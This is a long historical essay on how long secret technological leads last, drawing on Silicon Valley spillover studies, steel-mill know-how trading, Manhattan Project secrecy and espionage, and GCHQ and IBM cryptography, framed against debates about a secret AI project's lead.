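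Their data ran from September 2016 to November 2017 and covered 18,360 workplaces of firms that might apply for patents, all within 50 miles of Stanford University. If a phone appeared in one of these buildings during at least 20 different hours in a month, they assumed its owner worked there. They counted a meeting when workers from two workplaces were in the same place at the same time, and compared how often workers met with how often their firms cited each other's patents. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the data included 425,000 phones and 218 million encounters.

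People also arrange to meet those they want to learn from, so firms with similar interests might both meet more and cite each other more. To account for this, Atkin and his colleagues looked at neighbouring firms. Suppose a chip designer and a software company each have a neighbour, and the two neighbours work in unrelated industries. If the neighbours' workers often cross paths, the likely reason is the location of roads, homes and cafés, which will also bring the chip designers and programmers together. Using only the meetings they could predict this way, Atkin and his colleagues estimated that removing a quarter of all face-to-face meetings in Silicon Valley would reduce citations between its workplaces by about 8%. They also estimated that if a quarter of office workers stayed at home, meetings would fall by 17% and citations by 5.2%.

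The effect is real but fairly modest. If it scales proportionally, which is a crude assumption, removing every meeting would eliminate about a third of the citations. A secret team that moved to the desert would therefore block one way its rivals learn, but probably not the main one.

The phone data could not show whether two people in the same café spoke, or whether either revealed anything confidential. Patent citations also miss what firms leave out of patents, which includes most of what a secret team would want to hide. The studies of conferences and meetings are better evidence that contact helps people use one another's work than they are of how quickly a well-kept secret leaks.

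### A trade in secrets between steel mills

In 2011 Yudkowsky couldn't think of an industry whose firms share innovations and can punish those that take without sharing. Eric von Hippel had already described something close to this in *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988).

Von Hippel studied steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces and roll it into bars and other shapes. Of about 40 American producers, he interviewed managers at the four largest and at six others picked at random. He then added an eleventh, Quanex, because people at the other firms told him it behaved differently. All except Quanex routinely traded know-how they regarded as their own property, sometimes with direct competitors. At times they trained a competitor's workers at no charge or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

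The trade works through engineers who know each other. An engineer with a problem he can't solve phones someone at another firm whom he has met at a conference. The second engineer won't share an answer that is vital to his own firm's position, but he will share one that is merely useful if the caller seems to know enough to return the favour one day. Nobody keeps a record of these favours, but the caller feels a strong obligation to help when he is asked in turn.

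Managers knew about these trades and generally approved. Managers at Bayou Steel told von Hippel that how much they shared depended on what the other side knew. Chaparral let competitors visit its plants only if they let Chaparral visit theirs. People who take information without sharing any therefore stop getting answers to their questions.

Von Hippel explained this with a small model. Suppose two rivals each have one piece of know-how the other lacks. Each piece is worth *R* to a firm even if its rival has it too, and an additional Δ*R* if the rival does not. If they trade, each ends up with two shared pieces, worth 2*R*. If neither shares, each keeps one exclusive piece, worth *R* + Δ*R*. Trading is therefore better for both when *R* is larger than Δ*R*.

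If *R* is 10 and Δ*R* is 4, trading know-how gives each firm 20, while secrecy gives each 14. A firm could get 24 once by taking the other's know-how and giving nothing, which would leave the other with 10, but this would end the trade. Firms that expect to deal with each other for years do better by cooperating. If Δ*R* is 15 instead, secrecy gives each firm 25 and trading still gives 20, so they have no reason to trade.

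Firms gain from trading most know-how, because a competent engineer could work it out alone with enough time and money. Von Hippel gives the example of a factory making waferboard, a wood product like plywood, where a machine kept jamming. Competitors had found that the solution involved the wood's moisture, and they told the factory. The factory could have solved the problem itself or kept unjamming the machine.

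The same know-how can temporarily become too valuable to share. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they exchanged most things freely, but stopped when an important government contract was coming up. Their rivals could have worked out the answers themselves, but not before the deadline. The engineers started sharing again after the government awarded the contract.

Some know-how never becomes worth trading. Von Hippel's model predicts that a firm will hold back for years any know-how that depends on an unusual insight or a major research effort and that rivals can't easily reproduce. One minimill that was normally open with others had a small innovation in rolling steel, which for several years let it make a shape that some customers wanted and no other minimill could produce. It earned an extra $140 a ton, at a time when making a ton of ordinary wire rod cost a typical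 minimill $284. The firm seems to have lost its advantage only when its production people explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

The answer to Yudkowsky's question is yes, but the punishment is fairly weak, because a firm that one engineer refuses to help can ask another. Some mills told direct competitors nothing and traded information only with firms that sold elsewhere, but they knew those firms might pass it on. Equipment suppliers visited many plants, noticed what each had changed, and quickly spread the news.

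Steel may also be unusual. In pilot interviews, von Hippel and his students heard that trading was common in aerospace and among waferboard mills, but rare or absent among powdered-metal fabricators and makers of a biological enzyme. Von Hippel also cites the sociologist Harry Collins, who found a similar attitude among university and government laboratories working on one type of laser. They were selective about whom they told what, and nearly all preferred to give information to people who had something to return.

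An industry that shares its methods today may stop later. Bessen and Nuvolari (2019), in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, looked at three nineteenth-century cases in which inventors shared improvements with competitors and still made high profits for a decade or more. They argue that this happened because the new technology had not yet replaced an older, more expensive one. As long as many producers still use the old method, their costs keep the price up. If the old method costs $100 a unit and the new one $60, a producer using the new method can earn roughly $40 a unit before paying for equipment, and it loses little by helping another new producer that is too small to bring the price down.

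Such sharing can't last once the new producers have driven out the old ones and compete mainly with each other. Bessen and Nuvolari use this shift to explain why sharing was common but often temporary. A young industry may therefore look much more open than it will be when its leaders compete for the same customers.

### Why a secret team may leak more slowly

Firms accept leaks partly because they get something in return and partly because they have little choice. A minimill could keep competitors out of its plant, but it needed suppliers to repair its equipment, and customers wanted to see how it made their steel. In principle, a team that sells nothing can keep all these people out. Mansfield's average comes from firms that dealt with such outsiders, so it probably understates how long such a team could keep a secret.

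Von Hippel suggested another reason to be careful with that average. He wondered whether much of the rapid transfer Mansfield found came from deliberate trades, like those between the steel mills, rather than leaks. If so, the one-year average reflects how soon firms choose to share their know-how, and a firm that refused to trade could keep it longer. Mansfield's figures don't separate trades from leaks, and only information that reaches rivals against a firm's interests shows that the firm was unable to keep it secret.

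Von Hippel's model also supports Yudkowsky's view that competitors share less when they are racing for one great prize. If a discovery would let its owner dictate to everyone else, Δ*R* is enormous, so the model predicts complete secrecy, even in an industry where engineers usually talk freely.

Secrecy is harder to maintain if the lead consists of many small insights, as Hanson expected. Each insight matters little on its own, so an engineer who judges each request separately will give them away one by one, even if together they would have been decisive. To prevent this, managers would have to forbid trades that look harmless and often help the team. Engineers would also have to obey, and von Hippel found that in some industries they seemed to trade without their managers' approval.

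A team that forbids such trades also loses what it would have learned from them, and may not notice the loss. Quanex allowed no plant visits and believed this protected its know-how. It told von Hippel that it did not trade because it had nothing to learn from the other mills, but some of the people he interviewed there disagreed.

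## The Manhattan Project: a large secret and the lead it gave

A steel mill's methods spread through its suppliers and customers. A government at war can keep most of these outsiders away from a secret project, censor newspapers and read its employees' letters. The United States did all of this in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project is the strongest precedent for a state secretly developing a powerful technology first, because it succeeded and no other country had the bomb for the next four years.

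The Manhattan Project was far larger than the small team in Yudkowsky's scenario. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project*, it employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and had more than 30 sites in the United States, Britain and Canada. It cost nearly $2 billion, and over 80% of that paid for the plants that made the bombs' nuclear material, so less than a fifth went to working out how to make a bomb.

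### How the secrecy worked

The civilian committees that ran the early research limited what each scientist could know. After the Army took over in 1942, General Leslie Groves, the project's director, extended this policy of "compartmentalisation" to almost everything. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, people could have only the secret information they needed for their jobs. People worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work.

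The Army applied the rule to factories as well as laboratories. It divided the blueprints of its plants so that no single part revealed much, told manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and had plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At one plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making.

Laboratories exchanged information under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves met J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and Arthur Compton, who led a laboratory in Chicago. They agreed which facts could pass between the two laboratories and who could pass them on. Los Alamos was a remote site where censors read the mail. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* reports that every worker, scientist or builder, had to sign a pledge of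 silence.

The government also asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium. Compliance was voluntary, so security staff checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. They let newspapers near two of the plants print some local news, such as stories about land purchases, because they thought complete silence would attract more attention.

Even in wartime, the Manhattan Project's purpose was easier to hide than its spending. Most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for. Keeping them uninformed became harder once the project needed at least $600 million for a single year, and in 1944 officials told seven leading members about the bomb. Most of the others accepted their leaders' assurances. But Congressman Albert Engel had heard rumours of waste and wanted more information before he approved the next budget. In May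 1945 he and four colleagues toured the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

### What the compartments cost

Scientists complained most, because they were used to discussing their results with anyone. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that nobody had put two and two together "because the two two's were in a different compartment", and that the United States could otherwise have had the bomb 18 months earlier.

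Eighteen months would be a long delay, since only 43 months passed between the decision to expand the research in December 1941 and the first test. But this is one critic's estimate, made in hindsight, and nobody can check it by rerunning the project without compartments.

Other complaints were more modest. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month because he thought the policy made a very difficult job even harder. Compton suggested exempting more people from the restrictions. Many of the British scientists and officials who arrived in late 1942 thought compartments already made efficient work impossible. James Franck, another physicist on the project, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had to be strict, but said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

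Groves claimed that compartments made people more efficient because they had to stick to their own jobs. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial, but as only one of many critical parts of the project. This may explain much of the disagreement, because a builder loses little by not knowing what a plant is for, while a researcher often can't tell which of a colleague's results will matter.

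Oppenheimer insisted on weekly talks at Los Alamos where the leading scientists could discuss their problems openly. The Atomic Heritage Foundation describes this as an exception to the rule. The talks probably helped the research, but they also meant a spy among those scientists could learn a great deal.

### What the silence of the journals gave away

Physicists tried to hide their results before any government asked them to. News of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, reached America in January 1939. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes how Szilard tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission and share their results privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to delay a paper. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot and his colleagues published an important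 result that March and then declined to take part.

They had sensible reasons. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were pushing the plan. A laboratory that kept quiet could lose credit and funding to one that published. They also doubted that papers circulating privately in four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

Szilard argued that the Americans should withhold their results anyway. They could read Joliot's results while he could not read theirs, so he would eventually have to join them. Yudkowsky hoped for the same advantage in 2011, although Szilard wanted to use it to bring about an agreement. Fermi was not convinced, and physicists kept publishing freely for about another year.

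In 1940 American physicists set up a committee to which journal editors could send papers they were unsure about publishing. The physicist Henry Smyth, in the government's official account of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls this arrangement very successful. But he notes that the committee soon had almost nothing to review, because most physicists had gone into war work.

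The basic facts about fission were public by the spring of 1940, but the discoveries that led most directly to the bombs came that spring and stayed unpublished. Other scientists could still reach unpublished results on their own. Weart lists one example. Between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all found that a nuclear reactor would work if somebody could find the right material for it.

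The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics and concluded that the Americans had a secret project, according to The New York Review of Books in a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to start its own project. Flerov had also helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without any outside cause, and nobody in America had responded. This lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb, according to Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet programme and is quoted by JF Ptak Science Books.

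Flerov was right, but the lack of papers alone was only limited evidence of a bomb project. Physicists who had moved to radar would also have stopped publishing on fission, and Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists were doing other war work. According to a biographical article from Scientific Russia, Flerov returned from the front in 1943, once Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western project. The missing papers could suggest that someone thought a bomb was worth pursuing, but they gave no information about how to build one.

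### Careless talk and spies

The project's official history lists more than 1,500 leaks of secret information and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. The Federation of American Scientists, in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), judges that most of the leaks were accidents. In 1943, for instance, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the energy in uranium, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship* describes a press report that gave the location of Los Alamos and named Oppenheimer as the man in charge.

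None of this seems to have helped Germany or Japan much, and the project found no evidence of spying by either during the war. The Soviet Union, an ally, gained much more. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were Soviet spies, which would be at most about 130 people. It also reports that the spies together passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

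The two most important spies were Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis and joined the project with the British team. Hall, the project's youngest physicist, was 19 when he approached the Soviets. He told them that the Soviet Union should keep up with the work so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. A project that seems likely to let one country dictate to the rest may therefore give some of its staff a reason to leak.

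Compartmentalization offers little protection against people who need the secrets to do their jobs, and the project needed talent too badly to be choosy. Groves thought Oppenheimer was essential, so he cleared him to run Los Alamos despite Oppenheimer's past links to communists. That decision worked out well, but the same need for talent led the project to admit the spies Fuchs and Hall. Groves said after the war that his security staff had concentrated on careless talk rather than disloyalty. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and Army intelligence split responsibility for catching spies and were hostile to each other.

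Security agents uncovered Soviet spying at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago during the war, but learned of the spying at Los Alamos only afterwards. British and American intelligence did not identify Fuchs until 1949, when they decrypted Soviet messages. So when American officials debated in 1945 what they could safely publish, they did not know how much the Soviets already had.

### Why officials published the Smyth Report

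The government released Smyth's account on 11 August 1945, five days after dropping the first bomb on Japan. Some officials supported the release because they thought citizens of a democracy ought to know about something so important, and many expected the Soviets to get most of the information anyway. Officials also wanted to make clear what people could and could not discuss. Tens of thousands of former employees and many journalists were now eager to talk, and they would be less careful about what they disclosed than the government could be in an official report.

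It was therefore partly a leak in the sense used here, because the government published some results in order to contain others.

Groves thought the most advanced technical details were what mattered, and the report omitted them. His critics thought even a general outline would save a rival time. The historian Michael Gordin considers the critics "more right than wrong". The report revealed how large the effort had been and which methods might work, and readers could infer from its omissions that some others probably would not. Soviet managers also used it to teach nuclear engineering to thousands of new workers, and filled some of the gaps with information from spies.

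### How long the lead lasted

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, about four years and six weeks later, and Britain on 3 October 1952, more than seven years after the Americans.

A fully secret lead lasted only three weeks. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed everybody that a bomb worked, and the United States was then ahead because of what it could build and what it still kept secret. The Soviets had learned of the project long before, and by February 1943 American agents knew that they were getting information about the Berkeley laboratory. The leak time for the project's existence was therefore much shorter than the catch-up time for the bomb.

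Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. Holloway writes that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the West, so spying saved two or three years. Soviet scientists had done advanced work on fission before the war, and he argues that this is why they could make good use of what the spies brought them. Gordin doubts that the information necessarily saved any time, because the Soviets checked and rechecked it so laboriously. But he accepts that it made them much surer of success.

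*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* mostly sides with Holloway because checking a design is normally easier than producing one. That seems right, but the paper also describes his estimate as apparently a subjective guess.

On 20 August 1945, Stalin set up a special committee to build the bomb, and the first Soviet test came almost exactly four years later. The Americans took about three years and seven months from their decision to expand their programme to their first test. The Soviets therefore took slightly longer, even though they had an American design and the Smyth Report. This suggests that much of their time went into work that a stolen document could not shorten. It does not prove that Gordin is right, because their country was in ruins and they might have been slower still without help.

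### Why documents were not enough

Distrust was one obstacle to using stolen information. The Soviets received the design they copied from two separate spies, which reassured them that it was not an American trick. The leaders of their project had reason to think Stalin would have them executed if the first test failed, so they had good cause to check everything. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that distrust also limited how much spies with know-how could contribute after they left for the Soviet Union, and gives George Koval and Oscar Seborer as examples.

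The Soviets were also short of good uranium ore, because the Western allies had tried to buy up the world's best supplies. The stolen design let the Soviets make do with poorer ore, so the leak weakened the allies' attempt to control materials. The Soviets also seized uranium in defeated Germany and its neighbours, which by their own account saved them at least a year.

The Soviets then had to build the plants. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a book on the subject, reports that hundreds of thousands of people, including builders, worked at the sites in the late 1940s. A rival without a police state and a centrally commanded economy might have needed far longer to find that many workers.

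Britain offers a partial test of whether a lack of tacit knowledge held the Soviets back. British scientists had worked on the American project, and after the war Fuchs worked at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, Britain should have been well ahead of the Soviet Union, but it tested its first bomb three years after the Soviets did.

The test is not clean, however. The Americans had used compartments as an excuse to withhold information from the British, so British scientists knew some parts of the work much better than others. In 1946 Congress passed a law that placed atomic information under strict control and largely ended cooperation with Britain. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes it as the first American law to set up a programme for restricting information. The British government did not decide to build a bomb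 until January 1947, and it had much less money to spend. The work took five years and nine months from that decision. Britain's experience shows that skilled people cannot quickly replace factories and funding, but it is weak evidence of how much their skill was worth.

A stolen AI training method is like a bomb design, while stolen model weights are closer to a finished bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stealing abstract ideas will matter less if progress comes mainly from making AI systems larger.

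### Why the monopoly did not become dominance

Readers of Grace's summary of Bostrom argued over whether the United States' four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb gave it a decisive lead. Joshua Fox thought that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with its few early bombs and then quickly made more. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it, even if the bombers had got through. The reader added that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

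A third reader, Larks, thought that the United States would probably not have tried even with a 50% chance of success if failure meant its own destruction. Grace pointed out that any such victory would have belonged to a large country, and that a small group within it would have found it hard to dominate the world that way. The scientists and generals who built the bomb did not get to decide alone what to do with it.

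Nobody can know what would have happened in such a war, but having the bomb did not get the United States what it wanted. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. According to one of Grace's readers, the Soviets objected that they would be outvoted. The discovery that year of the Soviet spy Alan Nunn May might also have made an agreement less likely.

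The monopoly did have some influence, and seems to have made Stalin more cautious while it lasted. He did not think the bomb very important in itself, but he knew that the Americans did. In 1948 he refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared that the United States would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he thought his own bomb would deter the Americans. So if spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by even a year or two, or merely made Stalin surer of getting one, it may have affected whether and when the Korean War began.

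The lead was not decisive, partly because the United States had too few bombs at first and partly because it was unwilling to use them for conquest. A less scrupulous team with a similar lead might have gained more, though it too would have had too few bombs at first.

### Bostrom's table of lags

A table in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares when different countries first achieved strategic technologies, including nuclear weapons and space flight. Grace summarises the pattern as a gap of a few months to a few years between the leading project and the next. The four-year gap between the first American and Soviet bombs is therefore towards the long end.

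The gap was shorter in space flight. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed less than four months later. For the hydrogen bomb, the gap depends on what counts as matching it. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a weaker kind nine months later but took three years to match the American design.

These lags are good evidence that rich states competing for the same goal seldom stay far apart for long, but weak evidence about a project with no serious competitor, because a table of races would not include one. We also can't tell from the lags why the second country caught up. It may have stolen the method, seen that the first country had succeeded, or been close to success already. The lags are also measured between first successes, which may come years before a country has enough weapons or rockets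 to change the balance of power.

Bostrom argues that even a short lag could be decisive if AI progress accelerates sharply, because a project slightly behind could still have far less capable AI when the leader reaches superintelligence. In a hypothetical race where two projects improve equally fast but one is four months behind, the leader's systems would be about 12% more capable if capability doubled every two years, and 16 times as capable if it doubled every month.

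## Secret cryptography at GCHQ and the NSA

An intelligence agency can use a mathematical discovery for years without revealing it, whereas the United States revealed the atomic bomb by using it. This makes the NSA, which Yudkowsky cited in 2011 as an example of successful secrecy, a harder case for Hanson. The dates of two such secrets are known because outsiders later made the same discoveries and published them. One belonged to GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), the NSA's British counterpart, and the other to IBM, which kept quiet at the NSA's request.

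### A code that needs no shared secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a key, a secret setting used to scramble and unscramble the messages. Delivering keys safely to every user was slow and expensive for an army. It also seemed unavoidable, because the recipient had to know something that an eavesdropper didn't.

Public-key cryptography solves this problem. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares it to a padlock. Bob leaves unlocked padlocks at post offices and keeps the only key. Alice puts a message in a box, snaps one of Bob's padlocks shut and posts it. Anyone can close the padlock but only Bob can open it, and he never has to send anyone the key.

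James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, got the idea from a wartime report by the Bell telephone company. Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the report proposed having the person listening to a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards, so that an eavesdropper would hear only noise. The listener would need no key, because he had helped to hide the message. Ellis wondered in bed one night whether ordinary codes could work this way too, and within minutes he had proved that they could in principle. His proof used impossibly large tables of numbers, so he still lacked a practical method.

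Clifford Cocks found a scheme for non-secret encryption in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. He had left a doctorate in number theory unfinished. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, a colleague described the problem to him one afternoon and he worked out the basis of a solution at home that evening. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) sets out the scheme, in which the recipient multiplies two large primes and announces the product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but decrypting it requires the two primes.

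If the recipient chooses the tiny primes 3 and 5, he announces their product, 15. To send the number 2, the sender multiplies fifteen 2s together, divides by 15 and transmits the remainder, which is 8. The recipient uses the primes to calculate the number 7. He then multiplies seven 8s together, divides by 15 and gets back the remainder 2. An eavesdropper can easily see that 15 is 3 × 5, but he can't do the same for a number hundreds of digits long.

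Another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, soon added a different scheme. The method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) works like putting two padlocks on one box. The sender locks the box and sends it, the recipient adds a second padlock and returns it, the sender removes the first, and the recipient can then open it. Williamson later simplified the scheme so that each person picks a secret number and sends the other a number calculated from it. Both can then work out the same key, but an eavesdropper who has seen everything they sent cannot.

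### How long the lead lasted

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, and in November they published a key-agreement method nearly identical to Williamson's simpler one. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), followed in April 1977 with a variant of Cocks's scheme, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ disclosed its own work in December 1997.

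| Step | At GCHQ | In the open | GCHQ's lead | Time until GCHQ disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | almost 28 years |
| A scheme using two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | 24 years |
| Agreeing on a key by exchanging numbers | between January 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months | 21 to 24 years |

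The last lead is uncertain because Williamson's January 1974 paper contains only the two-padlock scheme. *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) describes the simpler scheme, but it dates from August 1976, two months after Diffie and Hellman's conference. Ellis says Williamson had thought of the simpler scheme much earlier, but doesn't say when.

All these dates depend on GCHQ's own documents. Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reported in 1999 that historians were unhappy that GCHQ had released the papers only as web pages, which nobody could compare with the originals. But Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim, and in 2016 GCHQ published facsimiles of Ellis's 1970 papers.

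GCHQ therefore kept its secret for more than four times as long as its lead lasted. The lead seems to have ended through independent discovery rather than a leak, since the NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to classified material. After 1977 GCHQ had little to hide except that it had been first, and even that did not stay entirely secret. In the early 1980s Diffie heard that Bobby Inman, a former head of the NSA, had claimed that the NSA discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Nobody has substantiated this claim. Campbell suspects that Inman had heard about the British work, and GCHQ did share Cocks's idea with its intelligence allies.

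Outsiders also moved faster once they had the idea. They went from Diffie and Hellman's proposal to RSA in ten months, while GCHQ took almost four years to go from Ellis's proof to Cocks's scheme. Ellis blamed his own weak number theory, and some of his colleagues thought the idea was crazy. Cocks, a newcomer trained in number theory, then solved the problem in one evening. In a larger community, someone like him would probably have come across it sooner.

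### What GCHQ did with its lead

GCHQ never used the discovery while it was ahead. Cocks told Chalkdust that the agency considered it very seriously but decided, correctly in his view, that it was too expensive. Ellis had been looking for a way to save money on distributing keys, and the necessary computing would have cost more than it saved. Williamson estimated that an ordinary small computer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, enough to encrypt roughly 200 characters of text. He thought special hardware could easily reach the speed of a telegraph.

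Williamson had also begun to doubt the whole theory, because he could not prove that his method was secure. In his 1976 paper he asked for help from anyone who could find a flaw and admitted that he lacked the background to follow some of the relevant published research. Campbell points out that Williamson, unlike a university researcher, could not ask the best mathematicians in the world.

GCHQ may also have failed to recognize the importance of its discovery. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the agency missed the most important uses because an army can distribute keys through its chain of command and has little need to write to strangers. He is too harsh in one respect, since Ellis was trying to solve key distribution from the start. But Schneier also says that the British never thought of digital signatures, which use the same mathematics to prove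 who sent a message.

The lead therefore gave GCHQ almost nothing, and secrecy may have cost its own side something. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of systems for checking arms-control treaties first learned of the idea from *Scientific American*, and started work on it immediately. By 1986 the United States had equipment using RSA buried around a Soviet nuclear test site. The first military device to use public-key cryptography also came in the 1980s, after academics had explained the technique in public. (Cocks himself found out about RSA by reading *Scientific American* at lunch.)

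### An attack that stayed secret for longer

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. The resulting cipher became an American national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, reveals that by 1974 he and his fellow IBM designers knew of a powerful attack on ciphers. They called it the "T attack", and others now call it differential cryptanalysis.

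DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes in part of the key and then uses eight fixed tables to replace small groups of bits with others. Someone without the key who tries to trace a message through these rounds quickly loses track of it. Differential cryptanalysis instead traces the difference between two messages. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a known way and gets a key holder to encrypt both. Each round mixes the same part of the key into both messages, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them.

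The tables then alter the difference in a way that is not quite random. For example, one particular change to one table's input produces a certain change in its output in 8 of 32 cases, when an even spread would give 2. The attacker uses many such biases to predict how the difference will change from round to round. When a pair of encrypted messages differs as he predicted, he can work out parts of the key.

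IBM's designers chose the tables so that no bias was stronger than 8 in 32, or one in four, and arranged the cipher so that an attacker would have to get through many tables. At those odds, an attacker would get through twenty tables about once in a trillion attempts. Even the improved attack that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later devised needs more than a million billion bytes of messages chosen by the attacker.

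IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith writes that after discussions with the NSA, the designers concluded that publishing the reasons would reveal the attack and weaken America's advantage over other countries. *Data Encryption Standard* quotes Walter Tuchman, one of the team, as saying that they numbered their documents and locked them in safes because the government considered them classified.

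Outsiders first showed signs of getting close in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. His method stayed secret for only about a year, until Sean Murphy published it in 1990. Several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. The lead had lasted about 16 years, and another four passed before Coppersmith explained what IBM had known.

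### Why the second lead lasted longer

Many people outside government needed a way to exchange keys, and Diffie and Hellman set out to find one. Far fewer had a professional reason to break ciphers, and before DES they had no national standard to practise on. This can't be the whole explanation, because the complete design of DES was in print for more than a decade before anyone published the attack, and researchers had even worked out some of IBM's design rules from the tables.

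Differential cryptanalysis was also easier to exploit in secret than public-key cryptography. Ellis wrote that cryptography is most valuable when potential enemies know as little as possible about it. Campbell thinks the success of open cryptography proved Ellis wrong, and that seems right for public-key methods, which are most useful when strangers can all use the same one. But an attack is most useful while cipher designers don't know to defend against it. IBM could use its knowledge of the attack to strengthen DES without telling anyone, and the NSA could in principle have used the attack against foreign ciphers. There is no public record of whether it did, but the later attacks on FEAL give some idea of what it might have gained.

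Outsiders could tell that IBM and the NSA were withholding something about DES, just as Flerov had noticed the missing physics papers. Many people suspected a deliberate weakness, but the secret was the reason for DES's strength.

### How the agencies kept secrets and still learned

Yudkowsky was right that an organisation can keep important ideas to itself for years if it cares enough. Cocks's note is only a few hundred words long, much like the single page of insights that Hanson thought would be easy to pass on, yet it stayed secret for 24 years. Ellis died shortly before GCHQ released his account. The agency's staff published nothing about their secret work, had no customers to impress and expected no public credit.

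Cryptographers working in secret could still be frank with each other. Cocks found GCHQ more collaborative than a university because people would share half-finished ideas without worrying about who got the credit. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, restricted sharing between its compartments. Ellis explained that cryptographers normally work in closed communities, with enough colleagues to maintain the quality of their work without revealing it to outsiders. IBM's community was small. Coppersmith names ten developers, including himself, and several consultants.

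The agencies could also read everything that outsiders published, as Yudkowsky hoped his own institute would. Williamson's 1976 paper draws on two textbooks and a journal article from that June. But GCHQ did not always have the time and expertise to keep up. Cocks could not follow all the theoretical research, and when he became chief mathematician he pushed for closer links with universities. GCHQ paid for research posts and later set up an institute in Bristol where academics spend half their time on its problems, which brought in knowledge without letting much out.

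This worked less well as the open community grew. Ellis admitted that GCHQ had not anticipated one major class of public-key schemes, although those schemes proved weak. *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much* (Pickens) reports that Brian Snow, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2010 that the agency had been far ahead of commercial cryptography in the 1980s but was by then only "a handful of years" ahead. Snow was speaking for himself (ADTmag, 2010), and nobody outside the agency can check his estimate.

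GCHQ became more open as outsiders had more to offer. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, Hannigan (2016) admitted that the agency had not been "instinctively keen to share" with academics. It had since published several of Cocks's later advances promptly, and even released details of a failed design so that others could learn from it. The steel mills that von Hippel studied also shared more with people who could give something in return.

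Cryptographic research is unusually easy to keep secret. It needs little equipment, so there are no huge factories to hide, and in the early 1970s few people outside governments worked on it. Even so, the lead in public-key cryptography lasted only a few years, and neither discovery let its owner dictate to anyone.

### Secrets that nobody has disclosed

Ellis explained that agencies normally reveal a secret only once they are sure that keeping it has no further benefit. The known cases are therefore mostly secrets that have stopped being useful, often because someone else made the same discovery. Suppose an agency makes ten discoveries. Outsiders rediscover seven of them after an average of five years, and the other three are still secret after fifty. A historian who can study only the seven will conclude that such leads last about five years.

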